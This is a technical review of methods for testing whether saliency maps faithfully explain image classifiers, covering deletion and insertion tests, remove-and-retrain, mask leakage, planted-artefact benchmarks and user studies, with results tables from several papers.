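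About 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90 per cent probability, that a 5 per cent change in ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, moves the output by more than 1 per cent. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the guarantee is practical to obtain for a specific suspicion about a few pixels but not for choosing among all the pixels of a photograph.

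## Does deleting the highlighted pixels show what the model used?

Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to change the input and run the model again. The deletion test does this for a whole map by removing parts of the image in order of their scores and measuring how fast the output falls. If the map is faithful in the sense of removal, the output should fall quickly. But removed pixels must be replaced with something, and much of the dispute about these tests concerns how the replacement affects the model.

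### Deletion and insertion curves

The tester first sorts the parts by score, replaces the top one with the same part of a reference image (usually black, grey or a blurred copy), and records the probability of the class. Next the tester replaces the top two parts, then the top three, until only the reference image is left. Plotting the probabilities gives the deletion curve. The insertion curve starts from the reference image and restores the original parts, again with the highest-scoring ones first. In the notation of Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, slightly simplified, the areas under the two curves are

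$$\text{del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P_c\big(x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P_c\big(x_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}\big)$$

where $x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}$ is the image without its top $k$ parts and $x_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}$ contains only those parts. A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

Suppose an image has four patches, and a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 when all four are missing. The ear patch adds 0.4, the muzzle 0.3, the collar 0.1 and the grass nothing, so the probability for the full image is 0.9.

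| Order | Output after each deletion | Deletion area | Output after each insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, muzzle, collar, grass | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.775 |
| Grass, collar, muzzle, ear | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.425 |
| Average of all orders | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.600 |

The last row is the random control, and without it we couldn't tell whether 0.225 is good. The areas depend only on how a map ranks the parts, so a map that scores the ear 100 and the muzzle 1 gets the same areas as one that scores them 4 and 3.

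The areas are also useless for comparing models. At $(1, 1)$, the deletion area for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ is 0.5 whichever input is deleted first, and for $x_1 x_2$ it is 0 in either order. Every map gets the same area on a given model, so the difference comes entirely from the models.

### Masked images are unlike the training data

A photograph with grey holes is an out-of-distribution input. The model's output may fall because the deleted pixels held information it used, or because it was not trained on images like this. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels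 therefore still held most of the information, and only about 13 of the 76 points lost by the original model reflect information that the new model could not recover.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) examined the mistakes a model makes when parts of an image are removed. When square patches of a flatworm photograph were blacked out, a ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Across many images, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze and carton. The network was apparently classifying the pattern of black patches. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its predictions were unrelated to the part still visible.

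This can make the deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues ranked image regions using four sets of scores: LIME scores for a ResNet, for a second ResNet trained from a different random start, and for a vision transformer, plus random scores. Removing the top regions changed the first ResNet's predictions about equally often in all four cases. LIME also hides regions to compute its scores, so the same problem affects the maps themselves. The top regions LIME chose for the first ResNet with eight different fill colours agreed hardly more than random selections would.

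A vision transformer accepts any number of patches, so the tester can drop a patch's vector instead of painting the patch black. When patches were dropped this way, a small vision transformer often kept its prediction even with large parts of the image gone, and the four maps gave different results. Deleting patches according to the transformer's own map changed its predictions fastest, followed by the map for a transformer trained from a different start. The random map and the ResNet's map had little effect. Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks on images with half the patches missing. This greatly changed how the ResNet responded to missing patches but barely changed the transformer's response, which is good evidence that the transformer could already handle them.

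Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found the same problem in a medical system. They tested maps for a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. One way of removing a patch was to fill it with a "black" value far below anything in the test scans. Another used the darkest value in the scan, and a third blocked the patch inside the attention computation. These are some of the deletion areas (lower is better):

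| Map | Black | Darkest value in scan | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout adds class gradients to attention rollout. When the deleted patches are filled with black, every map scores about the same as random. A model that gave the same answer for every scan would average 0.333 over the three classes, so the black patches seem to make the model's answer stop depending on the scan almost at once. When attention to the patches is blocked instead, the Grad-CAM and random scores differ widely.

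Much of that difference comes from whether the map is specific to one class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, the deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475. Plain attention rollout, which doesn't account for the class, scored 0.413. Comparing an attention map with a class-specific map therefore doesn't show that the use of attention caused the difference. The study tested one model, which was 57 per cent accurate, on 116 scans, so its ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere.

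### Training a new model on what is left

Hooker and colleagues' solution, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to retrain the model. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-scoring share of each image's pixels with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. The test images then resemble the ones the new network was trained on. If the map is good, the replaced pixels contained the information the network needs, so its accuracy should be low.

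They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes), removing 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the top-scoring pixels. They trained five times on each of the 540 altered datasets this produced. The two controls were random scores and a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector.

The results for ImageNet include two methods that combine gradients $g_k$ from noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. The two are closely related because

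$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k g_k^2 = \bar{g}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

where $\bar g$ is the ordinary SmoothGrad score. When that average is small, they give nearly the same map.

| Accuracy in per cent | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 | 67.63 |
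| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 | 53.38 |

Lower numbers are better in the three removal columns, and higher numbers in the last column. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation mostly did worse than choosing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every removal level, but Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when 10 per cent of pixels were removed. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better. On Birdsnap, removing the 90 per cent of pixels ranked highest by VarGrad applied to Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy to 5.20 per cent, compared with 38.12 per cent for random removal.

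One likely reason a map can do worse than random is that its scores are ranked from most positive to most negative. Removing the top 90 per cent therefore leaves the pixels with the most negative scores, which may matter a lot. With Guided Backpropagation, accuracy is 70.38 per cent using only the lowest-ranked tenth of pixels and 71.03 per cent using only the highest-ranked tenth, so the two ends of the ranking are almost equally informative. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, so that pixels were ranked by magnitude alone, all three methods did slightly better than random.

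Sign doesn't explain the much larger success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seem to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels. A newly trained network can recover a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't recover a whole object that way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. When they blurred their own method's maps, its ROAR result improved to match that of Grad-CAM, which produces smoother maps. Smoothness alone can therefore improve a result. Random pixels are a weak control for a map that removes solid regions, and random regions of similar size and shape would be fairer.

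The last column is the most relevant to choosing which part of an image to keep. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared was no better than random at choosing which tenth of the pixels to keep, although it was among the best at choosing which to remove. VarGrad's 53.38 per cent is even worse, but the two methods are so similar that a failed training run or a misprint may explain it. Integrated Gradients beat random by about 7 points on ImageNet, 14 on Food-101 and 25 on Birdsnap. Hooker and colleagues put little weight on the reverse test because it separates the methods less clearly, but it shows that a map that is bad at finding pixels to remove isn't necessarily bad at finding pixels to keep.

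### A different model answers a different question

ROAR evaluates one model's saliency maps by the accuracy of a new model trained without the highlighted pixels. If the new model does just as well, the original may have ignored those pixels, or it may have relied on them while the same information was available elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and test several levels of removal, arguing that accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of duplicated information is removed. This works if the map ranks all the copies highly, but a faithful map of a model that uses only one copy would not rank the others highly.

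They support retraining with an artificial dataset, but it also shows how the two kinds of test can disagree. Each example has 16 features:

$$x_i = 0.1\,(a_i z + \epsilon_i) + d_i\,\eta$$

Here $z$, $\eta$ and the $\epsilon_i$ are random numbers, and the label records whether $z$ is positive. Only $a_1$ to $a_4$ are nonzero, so the other twelve features contain only noise. Hooker and colleagues removed those twelve first, as if following the worst possible map's ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but stayed level until all twelve were gone when they retrained the model. They conclude that the test without retraining is wrong, because it makes useless features look important.

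Yet the original model probably does use them. Most of the noise comes from $\eta$, which all the features share, so a linear model can use the twelve noise features to cancel it. For example, suppose there are three features, $x_1 = z + \eta$, $x_2 = 2z + \eta$ and $x_3 = \eta$, and the model computes $x_1 - x_3 = z$. Replacing $x_3$ with its average of 0 changes the output to $z + \eta$, which often has the wrong sign. A new model trained without $x_3$ can compute $x_2 - x_1 = z$ and be just as accurate. Both test results are correct, because the original model depends on $x_3$ and the new one doesn't need it. ROAR is better than replacing features without retraining for deciding how to shrink a training set, but worse for debugging an existing model.

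### When the shape of the hole gives away the class

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new model can learn from where the pixels were deleted. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or the right. A perfect map highlights the object. Deleting those pixels leaves a grey area, and the new model predicts the class from the position of that area. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR rates the perfect map as useless.

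They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Mutual information, written $I$, measures in bits how much one variable tells us about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ and the filled-in image $x'$,

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the new model can be. The tester wants to measure the first term on the right, which is the class information in the remaining pixels beyond what the mask reveals. The second term is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would still add for someone who has already seen the filled-in image.

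With two equally common positions, the mask holds 1 bit and the remaining background holds none. If the fill is grey, the mask is visible in the image, so being told the mask separately would add nothing. The total is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill matches the background perfectly, the mask can't be seen, so being told it would add 1 bit. The total is then $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$ bits, and the new model has to guess, as it should when the object is gone.

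Rong and colleagues tested how much information real masks leak by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, against 85 per cent for a network given the full images. Leakage could also explain an odd result in Hooker and colleagues' data. On Birdsnap, the same method ranked best when the new model was given only the top 10 per cent of pixels (65.36 per cent accuracy) and among the worst when it was given only the bottom 10 per cent (64.54 per cent), where lower accuracy is better. The mask has the same outline in both cases and differs only in which side is filled in, so a network that uses the outline would do well in both.

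Rong and colleagues' remedy, called ROAD, makes the holes hard to see. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12, and adds a little noise. Where several neighbours are missing too, it solves for all of them together. They compared the rankings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under different versions of the test:

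| Rank correlation between | Average-colour fill | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| Removing high scores first and low scores first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Removing high scores first and low scores first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, high scores first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, low scores first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new fill, retraining made little difference to the ranking, so testers can skip it. Without retraining, evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. The SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients went from worst to best among four related methods when the highest-scoring pixels were deleted first. Its poor result in ROAR may therefore be due more to the grey fill than to the map.

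The tests can agree and still be wrong, because neighbour averages are also biased. They can restore a patch of sky almost perfectly but will smear an eye, so removing the eye harms the model's performance more than removing the sky, even if the model used both equally. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids leakage more directly. It chooses which patches to delete independently of the image, the label and the map, so the mask can't contain class information, and it matches the training images to the test images.

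### Tests that should agree but don't

Tests that remove the highest-scoring pixels first should favour the same saliency maps as tests that remove the lowest-scoring pixels first. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that the two can favour opposite maps. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with 86 per cent accuracy, removing the first 100 of 1,024 pixels. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, gradient times input did best if they filled the gaps with the average colour, and SHAP did best if they used random colours. When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, gradient times input came last with both fills, while an edge detector was among the best even though it does not use the model.

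They offer two explanations. First, an edge detector gives low scores to flat areas, and replacing a flat area with the average colour removes little that helps to recognize an object. Second, gradient times input and SHAP give negative scores to evidence against the class, so removing the lowest-scoring pixels first removes that evidence first. This can hardly raise the probability if the model is already certain, and its confidence was above 0.99 on 59 per cent of the images. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 0.8, these methods did beat random removal.

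The method with the best average score over many images also may not give the best map for a particular image, such as one patient's scan. Tomsett and colleagues ranked the maps separately for each image and measured the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector.

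Which saliency method scores best still depends on what replaces the deleted values. *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) replaces the selected parts with values from an adversarial copy of the input, made by nudging every value slightly in directions that increase the model's error. The paper compares this fill with zeros and with a version of ROAD, on images, sound and recordings of brain activity. In all six kinds of input, the method that scored best with the adversarial fill was different from the one that scored best with either of the others. For images, a SmoothGrad variant of Grad-CAM scored best with the adversarial fill, while Grad-CAM itself scored best with the other two.

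Hsieh and colleagues give two reasons to prefer their adversarial fill. The rankings from removing high-scoring parts first and low-scoring parts first agreed best with this fill in 30 of 48 settings, although in only 5 of 9 for images. They also checked whether random scores give the same curve in both directions, and found smaller gaps with their fill. This check is weaker than it looks, because with random scores the top fifth and the bottom fifth are each a random fifth of the parts, so the curves must agree on average whatever the fill. The adversarial fill also nudges values instead of removing them, so it tests something different. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, a small nudge changes nothing, although setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

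### Maps trained to do well on the test

Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion areas, rather than looking for a better theory of importance. Sorting pixels gives no useful gradient, so during training they use a soft version in which each region belongs partly to several ranks. Once trained, the network produces a map from the image and the class in a single pass. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a vision transformer, its maps had a deletion area of 0.138, better than the 0.142 of the best existing method in the comparison, but that method had the better insertion area (0.638 against 0.611). Three further training steps on each image improved the network's deletion area to 0.122 and its insertion area to 0.649.

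A saliency map trained to score well on a test may exploit the test's weaknesses. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels could exploit fine patterns that disrupt the model's output, as adversarial images do. They therefore rank whole regions, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalize isolated peaks. Their maps also scored best on ROAD, which wasn't used in training but is also a deletion test. They call the areas under the deletion and insertion curves proxies for the quality of an explanation. These scores also depend on the reference image. The insertion area of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.506 with a black reference to 0.614 with a blurred one, a change larger than the gap between it and the new method with either reference.

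Their transfer experiment gives the clearest evidence that maps made without any access to the tested model can score about as well as maps fitted to it. They took a map-drawing network trained for one vision transformer and used its maps, unchanged, to test another. The difference between insertion and deletion area was 0.650, compared with 0.624 for a rival method that optimizes each map for the tested model. In the opposite direction, the borrowed maps scored slightly lower than the rival's, at 0.683 against 0.708. Two good classifiers probably rely on much the same objects, so a network that is good at finding objects will score well for both. This may also be why Guided Backpropagation did well in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test.

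### What a good deletion score supports

A small area under the deletion curve is evidence only that replacing the highlighted parts with this fill lowers this model's output faster than replacing other parts does. The evidence is much stronger if the map does better than random regions of similar shape, if the result holds for several fills, and if the model can handle missing patches. A test of what is specific to one model should also include a map made for a different model, because a map that only locates objects may do just as well.

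The deletion area is less useful for deciding how much to discard. It averages over every amount of removal, but if a program keeps a fifth of the image, the relevant result is the one at that point. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the same deletion area, but Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better over the first 30 per cent of removal. Insertion is closer to this use because it measures the model's output when only the selected parts remain, but its curve shows only how the model responds to those parts on the background used in the test.

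## Do maps find the right region when the answer is known?

Deletion tests can mislead because they alter the image. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the training data or the network so that the prediction has to come from a known part of the image, then checking how much of the map falls on that part in unaltered test images. This question is easier than the one in the impossibility theorem, since the map only has to show where the cause is, not which way the output would move. The main difficulty is proving that the model uses the planted cause.

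### Planting a cause

Suppose the X-rays from a cancer centre all have a timestamp in the corner, and most show cancer. A model could learn the timestamp, the tumour or both, so a map that leaves out the timestamp may be right. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) remove this ambiguity. They give each image a new label by tossing a coin, then add an artefact such as a watermark only to the images with a positive label. Nothing else in the image predicts the label, so a model that reliably beats guessing on new images must use the artefact. If they instead keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, a model that ignores the artefact can't expect an accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$.

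A model can also base its decision on the absence of an artefact. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a blank top edge is enough to identify the second class. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the correct region to include every place where an artefact could appear.

It is easy to get the planted answer wrong. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early benchmark and found that some methods were more likely than others to give high scores to unimportant features. In one of its tasks, the model classifies backgrounds, and a high score counts as correct for an object that tends to appear with the label. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, the background alone determines the label, so a model could ignore the object. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes the right answer certain by using a fully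 synthetic setting, though the paper acknowledges that this may look primitive beside real data and networks.

### Scores for a region the network cannot see

The answer is also certain when part of the image can't affect the output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025) modified a VGG-16 so that the layers that choose the class receive nothing from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature maps. The other 5 rows still depend on a large part of the image, so only the bottom 54 of its 224 rows of pixels (24 per cent) can't affect the output. The modified network reached 66.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 71.5 per cent without the change.

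They then made images with one object in view and another of the same class in the blind strip, either by joining two photographs or with an image generator. They tested Grad-CAM and seven related methods. For each map, they took the square root of the sum of squared scores in the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. This ratio should be 0.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
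|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| XGradCAM | 0.238 | 0.228 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| AblationCAM | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.327 | 0.320 |
| EigenCAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| HiResCAM | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A map with the same score everywhere would get $\sqrt{0.24} \approx 0.49$. Grad-CAM therefore scores the visible part higher but still highlights some of the rest, and EigenCAM does slightly worse than a uniform map.

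The cause is Grad-CAM's averaging step, which gives each feature map a single weight for all positions. Suppose a feature map has activation 3 in a visible position and 4 in a blind one, and the output is twice the visible activation. The gradient is $(2, 0)$, which averages to 1, so Grad-CAM's scores are $(3, 4)$ and the blind position ranks first. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position, which gives $(6, 0)$.

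Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that this happens in a simple network with random weights, one linear layer after the convolution and more than 20 filters. Even if the linear layer ignores the lower half of the feature maps, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image isn't black. The proof covers only untrained networks, but the experiment shows the same effect after training. Grad-CAM passes the randomization tests, so those tests don't detect this error.

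### A cause the network has to use

Zhou and colleagues tested whether maps find a cause that the network can't do without. They used photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse, and five artefacts: blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise and a watermark. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with coin-toss labels and analysed the 70 per cent that reached over 95 per cent accuracy. These networks must get nearly all their accuracy from the artefact, so nearly all of the map should lie in its region $F$. The measure is that region's share of the absolute scores:

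$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put close to 100 per cent of the total score in the right region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent, but the regions covered 40 per cent of the image on average, so random scores would have put 40 per cent there. The maps often located a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction. During training, only SHAP's scores for watermarks rose steadily as the network came to rely more on the watermarks.

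They also varied $r$, so that the bird itself became partly useful. Shapley values give a lower limit for the artefact's share. Let $a(\cdot)$ be the accuracy a classifier can reach with only the named features. The artefact's Shapley value is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(\text{artefact}) - a(\varnothing) + a(\text{both}) - a(\text{bird})\big]$$

For a perfect classifier, $a(\text{artefact})$ and $a(\text{both})$ are 1, $a(\varnothing)$ is 0.5 and $a(\text{bird})$ is at most $r$. The artefact's value is therefore at least $(1.5 - r)/2$. The total to divide is 0.5, so the artefact's share is at least $1.5 - r$, or 70 per cent when $r = 0.8$. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other artefacts. The mismatch on the other artefacts is weaker evidence against SHAP than the coin-toss result, because the formula divides accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas SHAP divides the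 output for one image.

Attention did much worse on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. The model reached over 97 per cent accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6 per cent of the attention, though they made up 7.9 per cent of the words. One likely reason is that the model mixes information between neighbouring words before it computes attention, so a high weight on "beer" may reflect information from the article before it.

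### Gradients that highlight where the answer could have been

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found that gradient maps can highlight irrelevant parts of an image when the useful part moves from image to image. Each image in their dataset, BlockMNIST, has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square crossed by diagonal lines, whatever the class is. A ResNet-18 and a fully connected network both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet their gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

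Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps also highlight places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. They trained the same networks on images in which the digit was always at the top, and the gradient maps then highlighted only the digit. Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also highlighted both blocks when the digit's position varied. When the position was fixed, they all stopped highlighting the square, except LRP on the ResNet.

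They also proved that leakage can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer. In the simplest case, an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, the other nine are 0, and the class is the sign of the nonzero number. Among the classifiers that separate the classes by the widest margin is one that depends only on the sum $s = x_1 + \dots + x_5$. Up to a constant factor, it computes

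$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$$

The gradient is the same for each of the first five numbers, although four of them are 0 in any given input. It is 0 for the last five, which never matter.

This map correctly measures local sensitivity, because raising any of the five numbers slightly would raise the output. Shah and colleagues accept that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but people usually take a map to show what mattered in that particular image. The occlusion result also suggests that the BlockMNIST maps may be partly right, because covering parts of the square must have changed the logits, even though it hardly ever changed the predicted class.

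Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to increase its error, removed most of the leakage. The gradient maps of the resulting robust networks highlighted the digit and left the square dark. Shah and colleagues found a similar difference between ordinary and robust networks on photographs. They trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when they kept less than about 40 per cent of the pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. With three other architectures and 20 per cent of the pixels, the differences were about −5, 2 and 1 points for ordinary networks and about 15 points for robust ones.

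The retraining result may exaggerate the advantage, because a robust network's gradients tend to trace the object, and a new network can recognize the class partly from the shape of the mask. Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. More importantly, adversarial training produces a different model that is less sensitive to irrelevant details. Its map can be clean and correct without revealing anything about the ordinary network.

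### Simple and complex rules

All these networks could use a single region, but Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, also tested rules that involve several. Their images were black, 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white shapes in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Under a simple rule, the label depended only on the large box or only on the letter. Under a complex rule, it depended on both boxes, or one shape determined which of the others mattered. They trained a network for each of seven rules and checked its accuracy on every combination of shapes. A map succeeded if more than half of its total score lay on the relevant shapes.

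Under the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded for every combination of shapes that included both relevant and irrelevant ones. Results got worse with more shapes in the image, even when the extra shapes were irrelevant.

Under the complex rules, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached the threshold on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. Only one version of LRP, under one rule, succeeded for every combination. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every shape whatever the rule was, so a user couldn't work out the rule from the maps. Other types of network gave similar results. Robust training helped the gradient and SmoothGrad under the simple rules, but all methods still did worse under the complex ones. When Kim and colleagues put photographs of baseball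 stadiums behind the shapes, every method scored far below the threshold for its worst combination, even under a simple rule.

Some of these failures may come from how the benchmark defines the right answer. Under one rule, if the small box is present, the label is positive only when the large box is there too. If the small box is missing, the label is positive for B and negative for A. An image with the small box and an A but no large box therefore has a negative label, and the benchmark's correct map highlights the small box and not the letter. But removing either one leaves the label negative. A method that measures how much the output changes when a shape is removed could correctly give both a score of about 0. One score per shape can't show that the small box determines whether the letter matters.

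### Where maps did well

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They used a network that answers questions about computer-drawn scenes, and tested it on 10,000 scenes with 3 to 10 solid shapes on a plain grey surface. Simple questions, such as what colour the small cube is, concern a single object, and the network answered 98.2 per cent of them correctly. One measure of the maps was the share of the total score that lay on the object the question was about, and another used only the ranking of the pixels.

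LRP did best among the ten methods, and Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation also did well. Integrated Gradients, LRP and a close variant of LRP each put over 90 per cent of the total score on objects of some kind, leaving less than 10 per cent on the background. None of the other methods put more than 73 per cent on objects. Grad-CAM was one of the two worst methods. The methods generally scored higher when the network was very confident and when the object was large.

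Arras and colleagues assumed that the network used the object each question was about, without forcing it to, and they checked this assumption. They restricted the test to questions about an object's colour, which can be answered only by looking at the object. This raised the scores of the three best methods by no more than 0.02.

They chose the best settings for each method using the right answers, which a user wouldn't have. Integrated Gradients put only 27 per cent of its score on the right object with a black baseline, but did much better with a grey one close to the background colour. SmoothGrad did at least 10 percentage points worse with the noise level and number of samples its inventors suggest. The best results for the share of the total score also came from squaring the scores, which favours maps with high peaks. If an object scores 3 and everything else scores 1, the object has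 75 per cent of the total before squaring and 90 per cent after.

LRP succeeds here, and its best version uses essentially the $z^+$ rule in the hidden layers. Sixt and colleagues had found that maps made with this rule hardly depend on the class (here, the answer), but they can still depend on the question, because the question affects the activations in this network's hidden layers. A map can therefore locate the cube without showing why the network answered "red" rather than "blue". Arras and colleagues argue that such questions are a fairer test than ordinary photographs, because the network has to select one object from many.

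### Can people find a fault with a map?

A map that marks the right region may still not help the person looking at it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures with every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network was 97 per cent accurate on the backgrounds alone. Maps from 13 of 15 methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70 with a mask of the background, while VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second reference, but that reference weighted the mask by the same method's map of the empty background, so the score partly measures whether the method is consistent.

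Zhou and colleagues dispute that the background is the only right answer. They trained a model on the same data and found that it was also accurate when given only the animal. A map that highlights both the animal and the background might therefore be correct.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling classifiers of dog breeds. The participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for a model that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predictions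 were visibly wrong. The maps were also little help with mislabelled training examples, since correct and incorrect labels led to similar maps.

A later study measured false alarms. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To find out whether a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had the shortcut in training. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time. Both kinds of model then received images with the tag, and the researchers compared each map with a mask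 of the tag:

| SSIM with a mask of the tag | Hands, faulty model | Hands, normal model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

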